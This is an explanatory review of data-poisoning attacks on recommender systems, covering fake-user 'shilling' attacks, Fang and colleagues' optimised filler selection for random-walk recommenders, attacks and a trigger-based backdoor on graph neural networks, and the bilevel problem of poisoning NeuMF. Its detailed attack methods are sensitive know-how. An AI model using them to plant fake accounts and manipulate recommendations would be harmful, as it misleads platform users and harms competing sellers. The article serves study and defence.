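# Poisoning attacks on graph-based and deep-learning recommender systems, and how they relate to model extraction

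## Recommender systems and the fake user

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person is likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse. Shops use them to suggest products, video services to suggest films, and news sites to decide which stories a reader sees. Many rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the recorded ratings, clicks and purchases of many others. The method works only if most of that behaviour is genuine, but on most platforms anyone can open an account and add fake behaviour.

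Data poisoning exploits this openness. An attacker registers fake accounts and has them rate or click items according to a plan, so that the system learns from false records along with real ones. In model extraction, the attacker instead queries a recommender and uses its outputs to train a copy. This leaves the original unchanged, but the copy may help the attacker plan a later poisoning attack.

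The usual motive for poisoning is commercial. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of companies that pay people a small fee per rating to praise their products or run down a competitor's. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, cite an earlier, related case in which Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 to promoting films with quotes from critics who did not exist. Many papers still call data poisoning "shilling" because of their title. They also use "push" for promoting an item and "nuke" for demoting one. Most later work studies only pushing, on the grounds that an attacker can demote an item by promoting others above it.

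### From a table of ratings to a list

A recommender system works from a user-item matrix, a table with one row per user, one column per item and a rating or click in some of the cells. Most cells are empty. MovieLens 100K, a small film dataset used throughout this literature, has 100,000 ratings by 943 users of 1,682 films, so about 94% of its cells are empty. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) also uses Amazon Instant Video data, in which 99.91% of the cells are empty. The recommender computes a score for each empty cell in a user's row and shows the user the K items with the highest scores, known as the top-K list.

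For an attacker, only the top of the ranking matters. Lam and Riedl, who worked in the group that runs the MovieLens website, analyzed logs of 137,991 recommendation searches there and found that half ended within the first 40 films. Raising a film's predicted rating from two stars to three may therefore have no visible effect, while raising it from four to five can put it on the first page.

The families of recommender differ in how they fill the blanks. A neighbourhood-based system finds the users whose past ratings most resemble those of the person it is serving, and combines their opinions. In the version that Lam and Riedl attacked, the predicted rating of item i for user u is

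p(u,i) = r̄(u) + Σ w(u,v) · [r(v,i) − r̄(v)] / Σ |w(u,v)|

where the sums run over the neighbours v who have rated the item, r̄ is a user's average rating, and w(u,v) is the correlation between two users' ratings. In words: start from the user's own average, then move up or down according to how much the neighbours liked the item by their own standards, giving closer neighbours more weight. An item-based variant compares columns instead of rows, and predicts from the user's own ratings of similar items.

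Association-rule systems count which items occur together. If many people rate both A and B highly, someone who liked A is recommended B. Matrix factorisation assumes that a small number of hidden factors explain the whole table of ratings. It gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the user's list by the item's list. Graph-based systems treat the table as a network that links each user to the items they have rated, and score items by how often a random walk starting from the user visits them. Fang and colleagues say that YouTube has used association rules, Netflix matrix factorisation and eBay a graph-based system.

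Neural recommenders came later. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) focuses on one called neural matrix factorisation, or NeuMF. It runs the multiplication step of ordinary matrix factorisation alongside a multilayer neural network, used to capture patterns that multiplication misses, and merges the two results into one prediction.

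### A small example

Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005), in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, illustrate the attack with a toy bookshop. It has eight genuine readers, among them Alice, who rate books from 0 to 1. Eve, the author of Book 6, adds five accounts of her own. Some of the rows look like this:

| | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 | Book 5 | Book 6 | Correlation with Alice |
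|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | – | |
| User 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| User 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Attack 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Attack 2 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | – | 0.8 | 1.0 | none |

Suppose the shop predicts Alice's rating of a book by copying the rating of the most similar reader who has rated it. Before the attack, that reader for Book 6 is User 3, who hated it, so the prediction is 0.0. The prediction for Book 5 is 0.5, copied from User 4, so a list with room for one title would show Alice Book 5. After Eve adds her accounts, Attack 1 becomes Alice's nearest neighbour, the prediction for Book 6 rises to 1.0, and Book 6 replaces Book 5 on the list. Using the three nearest readers would not help much, since two of them would now be Eve's accounts.

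Eve's accounts are fake users, and Book 6 is the target item. The other books they rate are filler items, which let a fake user's ratings correlate with a real user's. Attack 2 also gives Book 6 full marks but has no effect on Alice. It gives the same rating to both books it shares with her, and constant ratings don't correlate with anything. A fake user who rated only the target would also have no effect, because it would share no books with her.

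Fillers similarly connect the target to real people's preferences in the other families of recommender. An association rule needs a second item that occurs with the target. In a graph, a random walk that reaches a filler item can step to the fake user and then to the target. In matrix factorisation, a lone rating of the target gives no information about which tastes the item matches. Fillers also help disguise the fake user, but an account that rates thousands of items looks suspicious, so both Fang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues cap the number of fillers per fake user. Fang and colleagues use ten by default in their experiments.

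Attack size is the number of fake users as a percentage of normal ones. Eve has five accounts against eight readers, so her attack size is 62.5%, far higher than a real platform would see. Most published experiments use 5% or less, and on MovieLens 100K, 1% means nine or ten accounts.

Researchers usually measure an attack's success by the hit ratio (HR@K), the fraction of genuine users whose top-K list contains the target item. In the toy shop, seven of the eight genuine readers have already rated Book 6, so the system cannot recommend it to them. The attack gets it recommended to the eighth, which raises the hit ratio at K = 1 from 0 to 1/8, or 0.125.

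### The early attacks

Eve's best account copies Alice's ratings exactly, and few attackers could do that. Early researchers nonetheless assumed that the attacker knew a great deal. *Promoting Recommendations* (O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre, 2002) presented an attack on collaborative filtering. In a fuller analysis in 2004, O'Mahony and colleagues built fake users by copying whole profiles from the system's own database and adding a biased rating for the target. Burke and colleagues call this a perfect-knowledge attack. It simplifies the theory, but they doubt that anyone could carry it out so accurately. Much of the later research was on how little an attacker needs to know.

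Lam and Riedl described two attacks that need only summary statistics. In the random attack, every fake user gives the target item the highest rating and draws ratings for all other items from a normal distribution centred on the average of all ratings in the system, which was 3.6 out of 5 in their data. The average attack draws each rating from a distribution centred on that item's own mean, which many sites publish, so the fake users agree more closely with majority opinion on each film.

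They tried both attacks on about a million MovieLens ratings by 7,463 users, adding between 25 and 100 fake users to promote 22 films. Under the user-based neighbourhood algorithm, a top-40 list contained 0.57 of the target films on average before the attack. With 100 fake users, an attack size of about 1.3%, the average attack raised that number by 1,918%, to about 11.5, and the random attack raised it by 1,649%. Item-based prediction was much more resistant, with fewer than one target film per list even under the strongest attack. The system's overall prediction error hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would probably have noticed nothing.

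The bandwagon attack needs even less inside knowledge, because anyone can find out which items are bestsellers. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) describes a fake user who gives the top rating to the target and a handful of bestsellers, and rates other items as in the random attack. A few bestsellers collect a large share of all ratings, so almost every genuine user has rated some of the same ones as the fake user. The attack worked about as well as the average attack against user-based systems, but both were weak against item-based systems.

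That weakness led the same group to the segment attack, which targets a particular audience by giving top marks to items it loves. To push a film to horror fans, the fake users give top marks to that film and to *Alien*, *Psycho* and *Jaws*, and rate everything else as low as possible. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, found that a 1% segment attack raised the predicted rating among those fans by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, even in an item-based system. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007) extended the simulations and found both neighbourhood designs highly vulnerable to some form of attack. O'Mahony and colleagues (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, mounted successful attacks even with little good information about the ratings.

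The random, average and bandwagon attacks are now used mainly as baselines, often in versions that differ from the originals. Lam and Riedl's fake users rated every film in the catalogue, because their algorithm discounted similarities based on only a few shared ratings. Fang and colleagues allow each fake user ten filler items, chosen at random. This limit seems likely to hurt the random attack in particular, since Williams and colleagues had observed that an average attack can do well with few fillers but a random attack usually needs a rating for every item.

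Their bandwagon attack differs more. Only a tenth of the fillers are "popular" items, so a fake user with ten fillers has one. Popularity here means a high average score rather than a large number of ratings, so a film that only two people rated can count as popular if both gave it top marks. The attack also draws the popular item's rating from the general bell curve instead of using the maximum. Huang and colleagues use a similar variant, but measure popularity by frequency for click data.

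Unsurprisingly, then, the three baselines performed almost alike in Fang and colleagues' tests on a graph-based recommender. On the Amazon data, with an attack size of 1%, the hit ratio of a randomly chosen target in top-10 lists rose from 0.0019 with no attack to 0.0377 under the random attack, 0.0397 under the average attack and 0.0372 under the bandwagon attack. These crude methods thus raised the target's exposure roughly twentyfold on Amazon, but by only about a third on MovieLens, where all three raised the hit ratio from 0.0022 to 0.0030. Fang and colleagues suspect that the Amazon data is easier to attack because it is sparser, which lets fake users resemble many real ones more easily. Later attacks instead choose fillers by solving an optimisation problem fitted to the particular algorithm.

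### Poisoning, profile pollution and the attacker's knowledge

All of these attacks work through training. The system learns from false ratings in the shared table, and recommendations change for people who had no contact with the attacker. Profile pollution instead targets one person at a time and requires no retraining. The attacker adds false actions to a real user's history, and the existing model responds to the altered history.

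The best-known demonstration, by Xing and colleagues, used cross-site request forgery, in which a web page causes a visitor's browser to send requests to another site where the visitor is logged in. YouTube, Amazon and Google search were all vulnerable at the time. The method is hard to scale because the attacker has to reach each victim separately. Huang and colleagues add that it does not work on item-to-item recommenders, since an item has no browsing history to pollute.

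The attacker's assumed knowledge also varies between papers. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the recommendation algorithm and its settings. In a grey-box setting, the attacker knows only part of this. Fang and colleagues, for example, assume the attacker knows the algorithm but not its key parameter. In a black-box setting, the attacker knows neither the algorithm nor its settings, and has to plan the attack using another model and hope that it transfers to the target.

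These labels describe what the attacker knows about the model, but can leave out much of what the attacker knows about the data. The black-box attacker in Fang and colleagues' experiments does not know which algorithm is running but still has the table of ratings, on the assumption that ratings are usually public and can be collected. Lam and Riedl assumed that the attacker could see only broad averages, not the table itself. Huang and colleagues vary knowledge of the data and the model separately. In one test the attacker sees 30% of the ratings, and in another the attacker does not know the network's architecture.

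## Poisoning a graph-based recommender

Early attacks picked a fake user's filler items at random or by popularity. Fang and colleagues instead calculated which fillers would most promote the target item in a graph-based recommender that ranks items by a random walk. They assumed the attacker knows the algorithm and has the user-item matrix.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker wants to promote one target item, t, and can afford m fake users. Each of them rates the target and at most n fillers, in whole numbers. Write h(t) for the target's hit ratio once the recommender has absorbed the fake ratings, and r(v,i) for the rating that fake user v gives item i, with 0 meaning no rating. The problem is then:

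maximise h(t)

subject to: each fake user v has at most n + 1 non-zero ratings, and every r(v,i) is one of 0, 1, …, r_max

Here r_max is the top rating, often 5, and the 1 in n + 1 counts the target item. As Fang and colleagues point out, this formulation describes the poisoning of any recommender, not just a graph-based one. Only the way h(t) depends on the ratings changes from one system to the next.

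The attacker cannot try every possibility. On MovieLens 100K, there are about 5 × 10²⁵ ways to choose ten fillers for a single fake user, before deciding how to rate them. The attacker also cannot start from a guess and improve it in small steps. The hit ratio counts only users who have the target in their top-K list, so it stays the same as the target rises in a user's ranking and jumps only when the target enters the top K. Between jumps, the attacker cannot tell from the hit ratio which small changes would help.

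Fang and colleagues call the problem NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast exact method. Their reasons are that the hit ratio depends on the ratings in a very complex way and that the ratings are whole numbers, but they give no proof. Whether or not the problem is NP-hard, it seems safe to say that an attacker has to approximate the solution.

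The formulation covers only promotion. Fang and colleagues justify this by saying that demotion is a special case of promotion. Demoting an item by promoting others makes sense in a graph-based recommender, because even a one-star rating adds a link to the item in the graph and so does not count against it as it would in a neighbourhood-based system.

But the remark leaves out that, to push an item from third place off a ten-item list, the attacker has to get eight other items to overtake it in the lists of the specific users who would have seen it. The problem above has a single target and counts every user equally, so the attacker would have to change both. Fang and colleagues did not test demotion, and their success at promotion is only weak evidence about it.

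### A random walk with restart

The recommender represents every user and every item as a node, and each rating as a link between a user and an item, weighted by the rating's value. To make recommendations for user u, the system uses a random walk that starts at u. At each step, the walk returns to u with probability α, the restart probability. Otherwise it follows a link from the current node, chosen with probability proportional to the link's weight. In the long run, the walk spends a fixed share of its time at each node. The system ranks the items that u has not rated by these shares and recommends the top K.

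The shares form a vector p_u that satisfies

p_u = (1 − α) · Qᵀ · p_u + α · e_u

where e_u is 1 for user u and 0 everywhere else. Q(x,y) is the weight of the link between x and y divided by the total weight of all x's links, which makes it the chance of stepping from x to y. Each row of Q therefore sums to one, and probability flows through the transpose, Qᵀ. Fang and colleagues print Q in this equation. Taken literally, that would rank items by their share of the walk divided by the total of their ratings, so the example below uses Qᵀ. To solve the equation, the system starts from any distribution and applies the right-hand side again and again until the numbers settle.

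A catalogue of three items is enough to show the attacker's difficulty. User 1 has rated A, user 2 has rated A and B, and nobody has rated the target, T. Every rating is 5, and the restart probability is 0.3. The system can recommend only one of user 1's two unseen items, B and T.

| Fake users added | Score of B for user 1 | Score of T for user 1 | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.057 | 0 | B |
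| Two, each rating A and T | 0.027 | 0.054 | T |
| Two, each rating B and T | 0.059 | 0.013 | B |

Both attacks use the same number of accounts and ratings, but only one works. When the fake users rate A, a walker from user 1 can reach T in three steps, through A and a fake user. The walker also becomes less likely to reach B. Before the attack, a walker leaving A went to user 2, and so towards B, half the time. With four people linked to A, that happens a quarter of the time, and B's score drops by more than half.

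Linking T to B is a weak attack, even though B is the item that T has to beat. The route from user 1 to T then takes five steps, through A, user 2, B and a fake user, and the walker often restarts before finishing it. The fake users also send the walker back to B, which raises B's score slightly above its level before the attack.

The number of accounts also matters. A single fake user rating A and T would have left B and T exactly tied at 0.037, because the fake user would have the same relation to T as user 2 has to B.

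### Building a fake user

On a real dataset nobody can spot the right fillers by eye. Fang and colleagues' method finds good ones with a series of approximations.

The method builds the fake users one at a time, adding each finished account to the matrix before starting the next. Later accounts can therefore complement earlier ones, but the method never revises a finished account. This replaces one enormous search with m smaller ones.

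While building a fake user v, the method lets ratings take fractional values. It gives v a weight w(v,i) between 0 and r_max for every item i in the catalogue, so a small change in a weight produces a small change in the random walk.

The hit ratio would still jump, so the method replaces it with a smooth stand-in, the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney loss. For one genuine user u it is

l_u = Σ g(p_ui − p_ut), with g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/b))

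where the sum runs over the items i on u's recommendation list, and p_ui and p_ut are the walk's scores for item i and for the target. The function g is an S-shaped curve. An item far ahead of the target adds nearly 1 to the loss, an item level with it adds 0.5, and an item far behind adds almost nothing. The constant b sets how sharp the curve is. Fang and colleagues use 0.01, so a lead of a few hundredths already counts as large.

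In the three-item example, user 1's loss measured against B is 0.997 before any attack. One fake user who rates A and T lowers it to 0.5, and a second lowers it to 0.064. Two fake users who rate B and T lower it only to 0.990. The first useful account therefore reduces the loss even if that account alone would not get T onto the list.

The method adds up the losses of all the genuine users who have not yet rated the target, and looks for the weights that minimise

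F(w_v) = ‖w_v‖² + λ · Σ l_u

The squared length ‖w_v‖² penalises large weights and is meant to represent the limit on fillers. It shrinks weights but doesn't restrict how many are above zero, so the attack enforces the limit only at the end. The constant λ, 0.01 in the experiments, balances the two parts.

Projected gradient descent does the minimising. At each round the method works out how F would respond to a slight increase in every weight, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers F, and pulls any weight that has strayed outside the range from 0 to r_max back to the nearest limit. The expensive part is finding how the walk responds. Differentiating the walk equation gives

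∂p_u/∂w = (1 − α) · (∂Qᵀ/∂w) · p_u + (1 − α) · Qᵀ · ∂p_u/∂w

The term containing ∂Qᵀ/∂w is the immediate change in where the walker steps next, and the other term carries that change through the rest of the graph. This is another linear system, which the method also solves iteratively, once for each genuine user.

The last step turns the weights into an ordinary-looking account. The fake user gives the target the maximum rating and rates the n items with the largest weights as fillers. Fang and colleagues consider the weights too approximate to serve as ratings, so the method instead draws each filler's rating from a normal distribution fitted to that item's genuine ratings and rounds it to a whole number.

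The finished account therefore differs from one made by the average attack only in its fillers, which the average attack picks at random. Comparing the two attacks measures how much choosing the fillers by calculation contributes to the attack's effect.

### Results when the attacker knows the algorithm

Fang and colleagues ran the attack in a white-box setting on MovieLens 100K and Amazon Instant Video, with ten filler items per fake user and top-10 recommendation lists. They targeted random items and unpopular items with at most five ratings, the latter to represent the case of a seller with a new product. Each hit ratio is an average over ten target items.

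| Data and target | No attack | Average attack, 1% | Optimised attack, 1% | Average attack, 5% | Optimised attack, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, random | 0.0022 | 0.0030 | 0.0069 | 0.0049 | 0.0168 |
| MovieLens, unpopular | 0 | 0 | 0.0042 | 0 | 0.0131 |
| Amazon, random | 0.0019 | 0.0397 | 0.0625 | 0.2775 | 0.2966 |
| Amazon, unpopular | 0.0001 | 0.0323 | 0.0576 | 0.2554 | 0.2845 |

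According to the paper's abstract, adding 1% fake users can get an item recommended to 580 times more people "in certain scenarios". This refers to unpopular Amazon videos, whose hit ratio rose from 0.0001 to 0.0576. The multiple is so large mainly because the initial hit ratio was tiny, equivalent to about half a user out of 5,073. That initial ratio is also rounded. Its true value could be anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.00015, so the multiple could be anywhere from about 380 to 1,150.

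With 51 fake accounts, the optimised attack put an unpopular video in front of about 292 of the 5,073 users. The average attack, which used the same number of accounts but no optimisation, reached about 164. Careful filler selection therefore exposed the video to about 128 more people, a 78% increase, but most of the often-quoted multiple comes from having fake users in the first place. With 5% fake users, the advantage shrank to about 11% because the average attack already reached a quarter of the platform's users.

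The results on MovieLens were nearly the opposite. The random, average and bandwagon attacks failed to get unpopular films recommended, even with 5% fake users. The optimised attack succeeded, so here the choice of fillers determined whether the attack worked. But with 1% fake users, about nine accounts, it reached only about four of the 943 users. With 5%, or 47 accounts, it reached about 12.

The optimised attack also tends to place the target higher on the list. In tests on MovieLens with 3% fake users and random targets, Fang and colleagues shortened the list to a single item. The optimised attack got the target onto that list for 0.24% of users, and no other attack did so for any. With 20 items on the list, it succeeded for only about twice as many users as the next-best attack. Fang and colleagues attribute the higher placement to the loss function, which keeps falling as the target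 moves above each further item.

All these figures are for an attacker who knows the restart probability. The attack remained partly effective when Fang and colleagues hid that probability from the attacker, replaced the graph-based recommender with matrix factorisation, or removed accounts that a detector had flagged.

### Why sparsity and fillers matter

Fang and colleagues suspect that sparse data is easier to attack, which fits the way a random walk works. Amazon videos have 4.5 ratings on average, and MovieLens films have 59. If a fake user rates a typical Amazon video, nearly a fifth of the random walks leaving that video will go to the fake user, compared with under 2% for a typical MovieLens film.

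The target item also gains more ratings, relative to the average, in the sparser Amazon dataset. At an attack size of 1%, 51 fake users give an Amazon video more than ten times the average number of ratings, while nine fake users leave a MovieLens film with far fewer than average. Fang and colleagues tested only these two datasets, which also differ in size and in what people were rating, so sparsity may not fully explain the difference.

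As the number of fillers grew, the hit ratio rose unsteadily on the Amazon data but fell on MovieLens. The fall is surprising because each filler connects the fake user to more people, which should help the attacker. Mobasher and colleagues had seen something similar with the average and bandwagon attacks, and Fang and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

Part of the answer may be that the walkers leaving a fake user are divided among all the items it rated. Each additional filler brings in more walkers, but it also gives them another item to move to besides the target. If a fake user rates the target 5 and ten fillers 3.5 each, only one in eight of the walkers leaving that user goes to the target.

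The three-item catalogue shows how an extra filler can ruin an attack. Two fake users who rated A and T got T recommended to user 1. If both also rate B, T's score drops from 0.054 to 0.038 and B's rises from 0.027 to 0.063, so the system recommends B again. Another filler's effect depends on whether it brings in more walkers than it leads away, and that balance could easily differ between sparse and dense datasets.

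### From random walks to graph neural networks

Fang and colleagues' recommender needs no training because it computes a walk directly from the ratings. They left recommenders built on graph convolutional networks, a type of graph neural network, to future work. Within a few years, "graph-based" had come to mean mostly these recommenders. Wang, Liu and Shen, in *Revisiting Item Promotion in GNN-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2023), trace their development from neural graph collaborative filtering in 2019 to LightGCN in 2020, which simplified the earlier model and improved the results. LightGCN has since become the standard target for attacks.

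LightGCN gives every user and every item an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns in training, much as matrix factorisation does. It then lets each node take in the embeddings of its neighbours:

h_v(k) = Σ h_u(k−1) / √(d_v · d_u)

Here h_v(k) is the embedding of node v after k rounds, the sum runs over v's neighbours u, and d is the number of links a node has. After one round, a user's embedding reflects the items the user chose, and after two it also reflects the other people who chose those items. LightGCN combines the embeddings from all the rounds and scores an item for a user by taking the dot product of their combined embeddings. Training adjusts the initial embeddings so that items people chose score higher than items they did not.

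A fake user can therefore influence the result in two ways. The new links change which embeddings mix, much as they redirect a random walk, and the fake choices change what the model learns. Wang, Liu and Shen's experiments give some idea of both effects, although they involve no fake users. Their attacker is a seller who wants to know which existing customers to persuade to endorse a product, for example with vouchers. These customers' real histories take the place of filler items.

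The method estimates how much each possible new link would raise the target's ranking, ignoring people who are unlikely to be won over, and picks the customers whose links would raise it most. Wang, Liu and Shen tested it on data from Gowalla, a service where people check in at places, by adding seven endorsements to unpopular places. When the model was not retrained, the target appeared in the top-50 lists of 41.4 other users on average, compared with 0.7 for seven customers picked at random. When they retrained the model from scratch on the altered data, the average fell to 23.4 for the method's picks and rose to 8.8 for the random picks. An attack planned on a frozen model can therefore look much stronger than it would be on a platform that retrains.

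A poisoner has to plan for that retraining because the fake data they choose changes the model they are attacking. Researchers usually write this as a bi-level problem. An inner step trains the recommender on genuine and fake data together, and an outer step adjusts the fake data to improve the target's position in the resulting model. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) notes that the approximate gradients earlier attacks used against matrix factorisation do not apply directly to graph neural networks. This makes the best attack on such a system harder to calculate, though fake users designed for another model may still affect it.

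### Attacks built for graph neural networks

Nguyen Thanh, Quach and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning GNN-based Recommender Systems with Generative Surrogate-based Attacks*, introduced GSPAttack, which uses a neural network to generate fake users and their interactions while learning a surrogate model of the recommender. The attack is also designed to keep recommendations accurate for every item except the target, a goal they call counterintuitive for an attacker but crucial to success. They report that GSPAttack beat all the attacks they compared it with on four datasets.

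Later reruns of GSPAttack produced very different results. Mu, Liu and colleagues, in *Trust-GRS* (2025), tested it and eleven other attacks on recommenders that use graph neural networks, with 5% fake users. GSPAttack got its targets into the top-50 lists of only about 0.2% of users on each of the three datasets. Most of the other attacks did no better, and the highest figure for any attack was 1.3%. Li, Jin and colleagues, in *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (2025), reported that GSPAttack succeeded with 63% to 75% of users. But they counted success only among a chosen group of target users and promoted 20 items at once, so their figures can't be compared directly with those in *Trust-GRS*.

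*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it runs ten earlier attacks and its own refinement under the same conditions. The number of fake users is 1% of the number of genuine users, and the measure is the share of users whose top-20 list includes at least one of five target items. On MovieLens-1M, a larger version of the film data, this share was 4.17% for LightGCN before any attack and 4.16% after the random attack. The better earlier attacks raised it to around 5%, and the best refined version raised it to 6.63%.

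These targets were a random mix of popular and unpopular films. When all five were unpopular, the share of users who would see any of them rose from 0.46% to at most 0.88%, nearly double but still a small fraction. This fits Fang and colleagues' results, where exposure grew by the largest factor for unpopular items, but slightly fewer people saw them than saw random ones.

The same benchmark casts doubt on sparsity as a general explanation for why some platforms are easier to poison. Its Amazon book data is the sparsest of its three datasets, with 0.06% of cells filled, yet the best attack there raised LightGCN's hit ratio by only 31%. The increase was 59% on MovieLens-1M, which has 1.17% of cells filled, and 116% on Gowalla, whose density lies between the two.

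### Are graph neural networks easier to poison?

Mu and colleagues say that graph-based recommenders are more vulnerable than matrix factorisation models, because mixing embeddings spreads a target's influence beyond the fake users' immediate neighbours. The benchmark partly supports this. On Gowalla, the best attack more than doubled LightGCN's hit ratio but raised those of two matrix factorisation models by only 37%. On the Amazon books data, however, the increase was about the same for all three models. The attackers always used a matrix factorisation model to plan their fake users, so the results also depend on how well each attack transferred to the model being tested.

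*GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (2020) found that the predictions of two graph-based systems fluctuated less than those of other methods as fake users increased, and attributes this to the additional information about users and items that those systems use. But it measured the accuracy of predicted ratings, which also hardly changed under Lam and Riedl's successful attacks, so steady accuracy is poor evidence that a system resists promotion.

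Many newer graph recommenders use contrastive learning, which can make them more vulnerable to poisoning. During training, the system makes two slightly altered versions of the graph and learns to give each user or item similar embeddings in both, while keeping the embeddings of different nodes apart. This usually improves recommendations and was supposed to make them more robust. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared four such systems with plain LightGCN on three datasets, using the simple random attack. All four kept their overall accuracy, but the target items gained more exposure in each of them than in LightGCN.

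Their explanation starts from the geometry of the embeddings. In LightGCN, popular items and active users crowd together while rarely chosen items sit at the edge, far from almost everybody. Contrastive learning spreads the embeddings more evenly. Wang, Gao and colleagues support this with an upper bound on the contrastive loss:

loss < N · max(σ′σ″) − Σ σ′σ″ + N log N

N is the number of users and items, and σ′ and σ″ are the singular values of the two sets of embeddings, which measure how much the embeddings vary in each direction. Training that lowers this bound limits the largest product and raises the total, so no single direction dominates. The derivation assumes that the two versions differ only in their singular values, and lowering the bound does not necessarily lower the loss. But the measured singular values flattened as predicted on all three datasets.

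The even spread brings neglected items closer to people who might like them. This helps legitimate new items, but it also helps attackers, who usually want to promote a neglected item. Wang, Gao and colleagues built an attack called CLeaR that increases the spread while promoting the target item.

How much this matters again depends on whether one measures the relative increase or the share of users reached. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, the best attack multiplied the hit ratio of unpopular films by 2.4 in SGL, a contrastive system, and by 1.9 in LightGCN. But SGL had started lower, and after the attack both systems showed a target film to just under 0.9% of users. CLeaR did not stand out in that benchmark, even against the contrastive systems it was designed to attack.

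### A backdoor with one fake user

Li and colleagues report that their attack on graph neural networks, using a single fake user, put target items in the top-10 lists of at least 99% of target users on all four of their datasets. On average, the target items filled 71% to 92% of those lists. The rival attacks did worse, even though they mostly used fake users equal in number to 5%, 10% or 20% of a user group.

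The attack is a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. Here the trigger is a fake user linked to all 20 target items. A small neural network computes the fake user's embedding from the average of the target items' embeddings. The attacker trains this network together with the recommender, using a loss with three terms. The first trains the model to rank the target items above their competitors when the trigger is present. The second keeps the competing items from drifting away from the target users, since that drift might reveal the backdoor before anyone uses it. The third is LightGCN's ordinary training loss.

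Li and colleagues' attacker therefore needs much more than a single account. The attacker must also take part in training the model and choose the fake user's embedding, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Fang and colleagues' attacker only registers accounts, rates items and waits for the platform to train its own model. Li and colleagues' result matters for a company that lets outsiders train its recommender, or whose training process someone has tampered with, but it does not show that one fake customer could take over a platform's recommendations.

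The backdoor is also less stealthy than the paper suggests. Li and colleagues report that recommendation accuracy fell by no more than about 5%. On the Amazon data, their accuracy measure fell from 0.2013 in a clean system to 0.1854 with the backdoor in place but unused, and to 0.1709 with the trigger present. The total drop is three percentage points, but the relative loss is 15%. On the other three datasets, the relative loss was between about 4% and 6%.

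## Poisoning a neural recommender

Fang and colleagues could calculate good fillers because a random walk turns ratings directly into recommendations. A neural recommender bases its recommendations on what it learned from training on the ratings, so the effect of a fake rating is much harder to trace. Huang and colleagues designed an attack for this kind of system and tested it on neural matrix factorisation (NeuMF).

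### How NeuMF scores an item

He, Nie and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering*, built NeuMF for implicit data, which record what people did but not how much they liked it. A cell of the user-item matrix holds 1 if the user has clicked, bought or rated the item, whatever the rating, and 0 otherwise.

The network's only inputs are a user ID and an item ID, which it uses to look up an embedding (a list of numbers) for each. NeuMF's two branches have separate embeddings, so every user and every item has two.

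The linear branch multiplies the user's list by the item's list, entry by entry. If the user's list is (0.9, 0.2) and a film's is (0.8, −0.5), the products are 0.72 and −0.10. Ordinary matrix factorisation would add them and use the total, 0.62, as its prediction. In the original design, the linear branch passes on the separate products, and the network learns how much weight to give each. Huang and colleagues instead describe the branch as computing the total.

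The multilayer branch joins its own two lists end to end and feeds them through several layers of artificial neurons. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and sets any negative result to zero. That small step is what makes this branch nonlinear. The final layer combines the two branches:

ŷ(u,i) = σ(h · [p_u ⊙ q_i , z_ui])

Here p_u ⊙ q_i is the list of products from the linear branch, z_ui is the output of the multilayer branch, and h holds one learned weight for each number in the combined list. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the embeddings and all the weights together so that recorded interactions score close to 1 and a random sample of unrecorded ones scores close to 0.

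He and colleagues found that NeuMF beat two strong matrix factorisation methods by nearly 5% on average. Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) re-examined those experiments in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* and found that a simple dot product with properly chosen settings did substantially better than the learned network. They also concluded that multilayer networks require too much computation for item recommendation on a live service. NeuMF may therefore be a poor guide to what large platforms use, but it is still a fair test of whether an attack can handle a system that has to be trained.

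### Why the graph attack does not carry over

Let x be a fake user's ratings, w* the embeddings and weights that training produces, and F the attacker's loss. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, split the effect of a small change in x into two parts:

dF/dx = ∂F/∂x + (∂F/∂w*) · (∂w*/∂x)

The term ∂F/∂x is the direct effect of the fake ratings, with the trained model held fixed. The other term is their effect through training. In a random-walk recommender, they have only a direct effect. In NeuMF and most other embedding-based recommenders, the direct effect is zero, because a genuine user's score is computed from embeddings and weights, and fake ratings affect it only by changing what the model learns.

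An attacker targeting NeuMF also can't use a shortcut that works on image classifiers, which is to calculate how the output would change if one pixel were slightly brighter. NeuMF's inputs are ID numbers with nothing between user 17 and user 18, so the attacker can't change an input slightly.

This leaves a bilevel problem like the one for graph neural networks:

minimise G(y_v, w*) over the fake user's ratings y_v

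subject to: w* is the w that minimises L(w, Y ∪ y_v)

Y is the existing user-item matrix, L is the recommender's ordinary training loss, and G is the loss that measures how far the attacker is from succeeding. The attacker would have to retrain the model to see the effect of any change to y_v. Huang and colleagues estimate that this could take thousands of rounds for each fake user.

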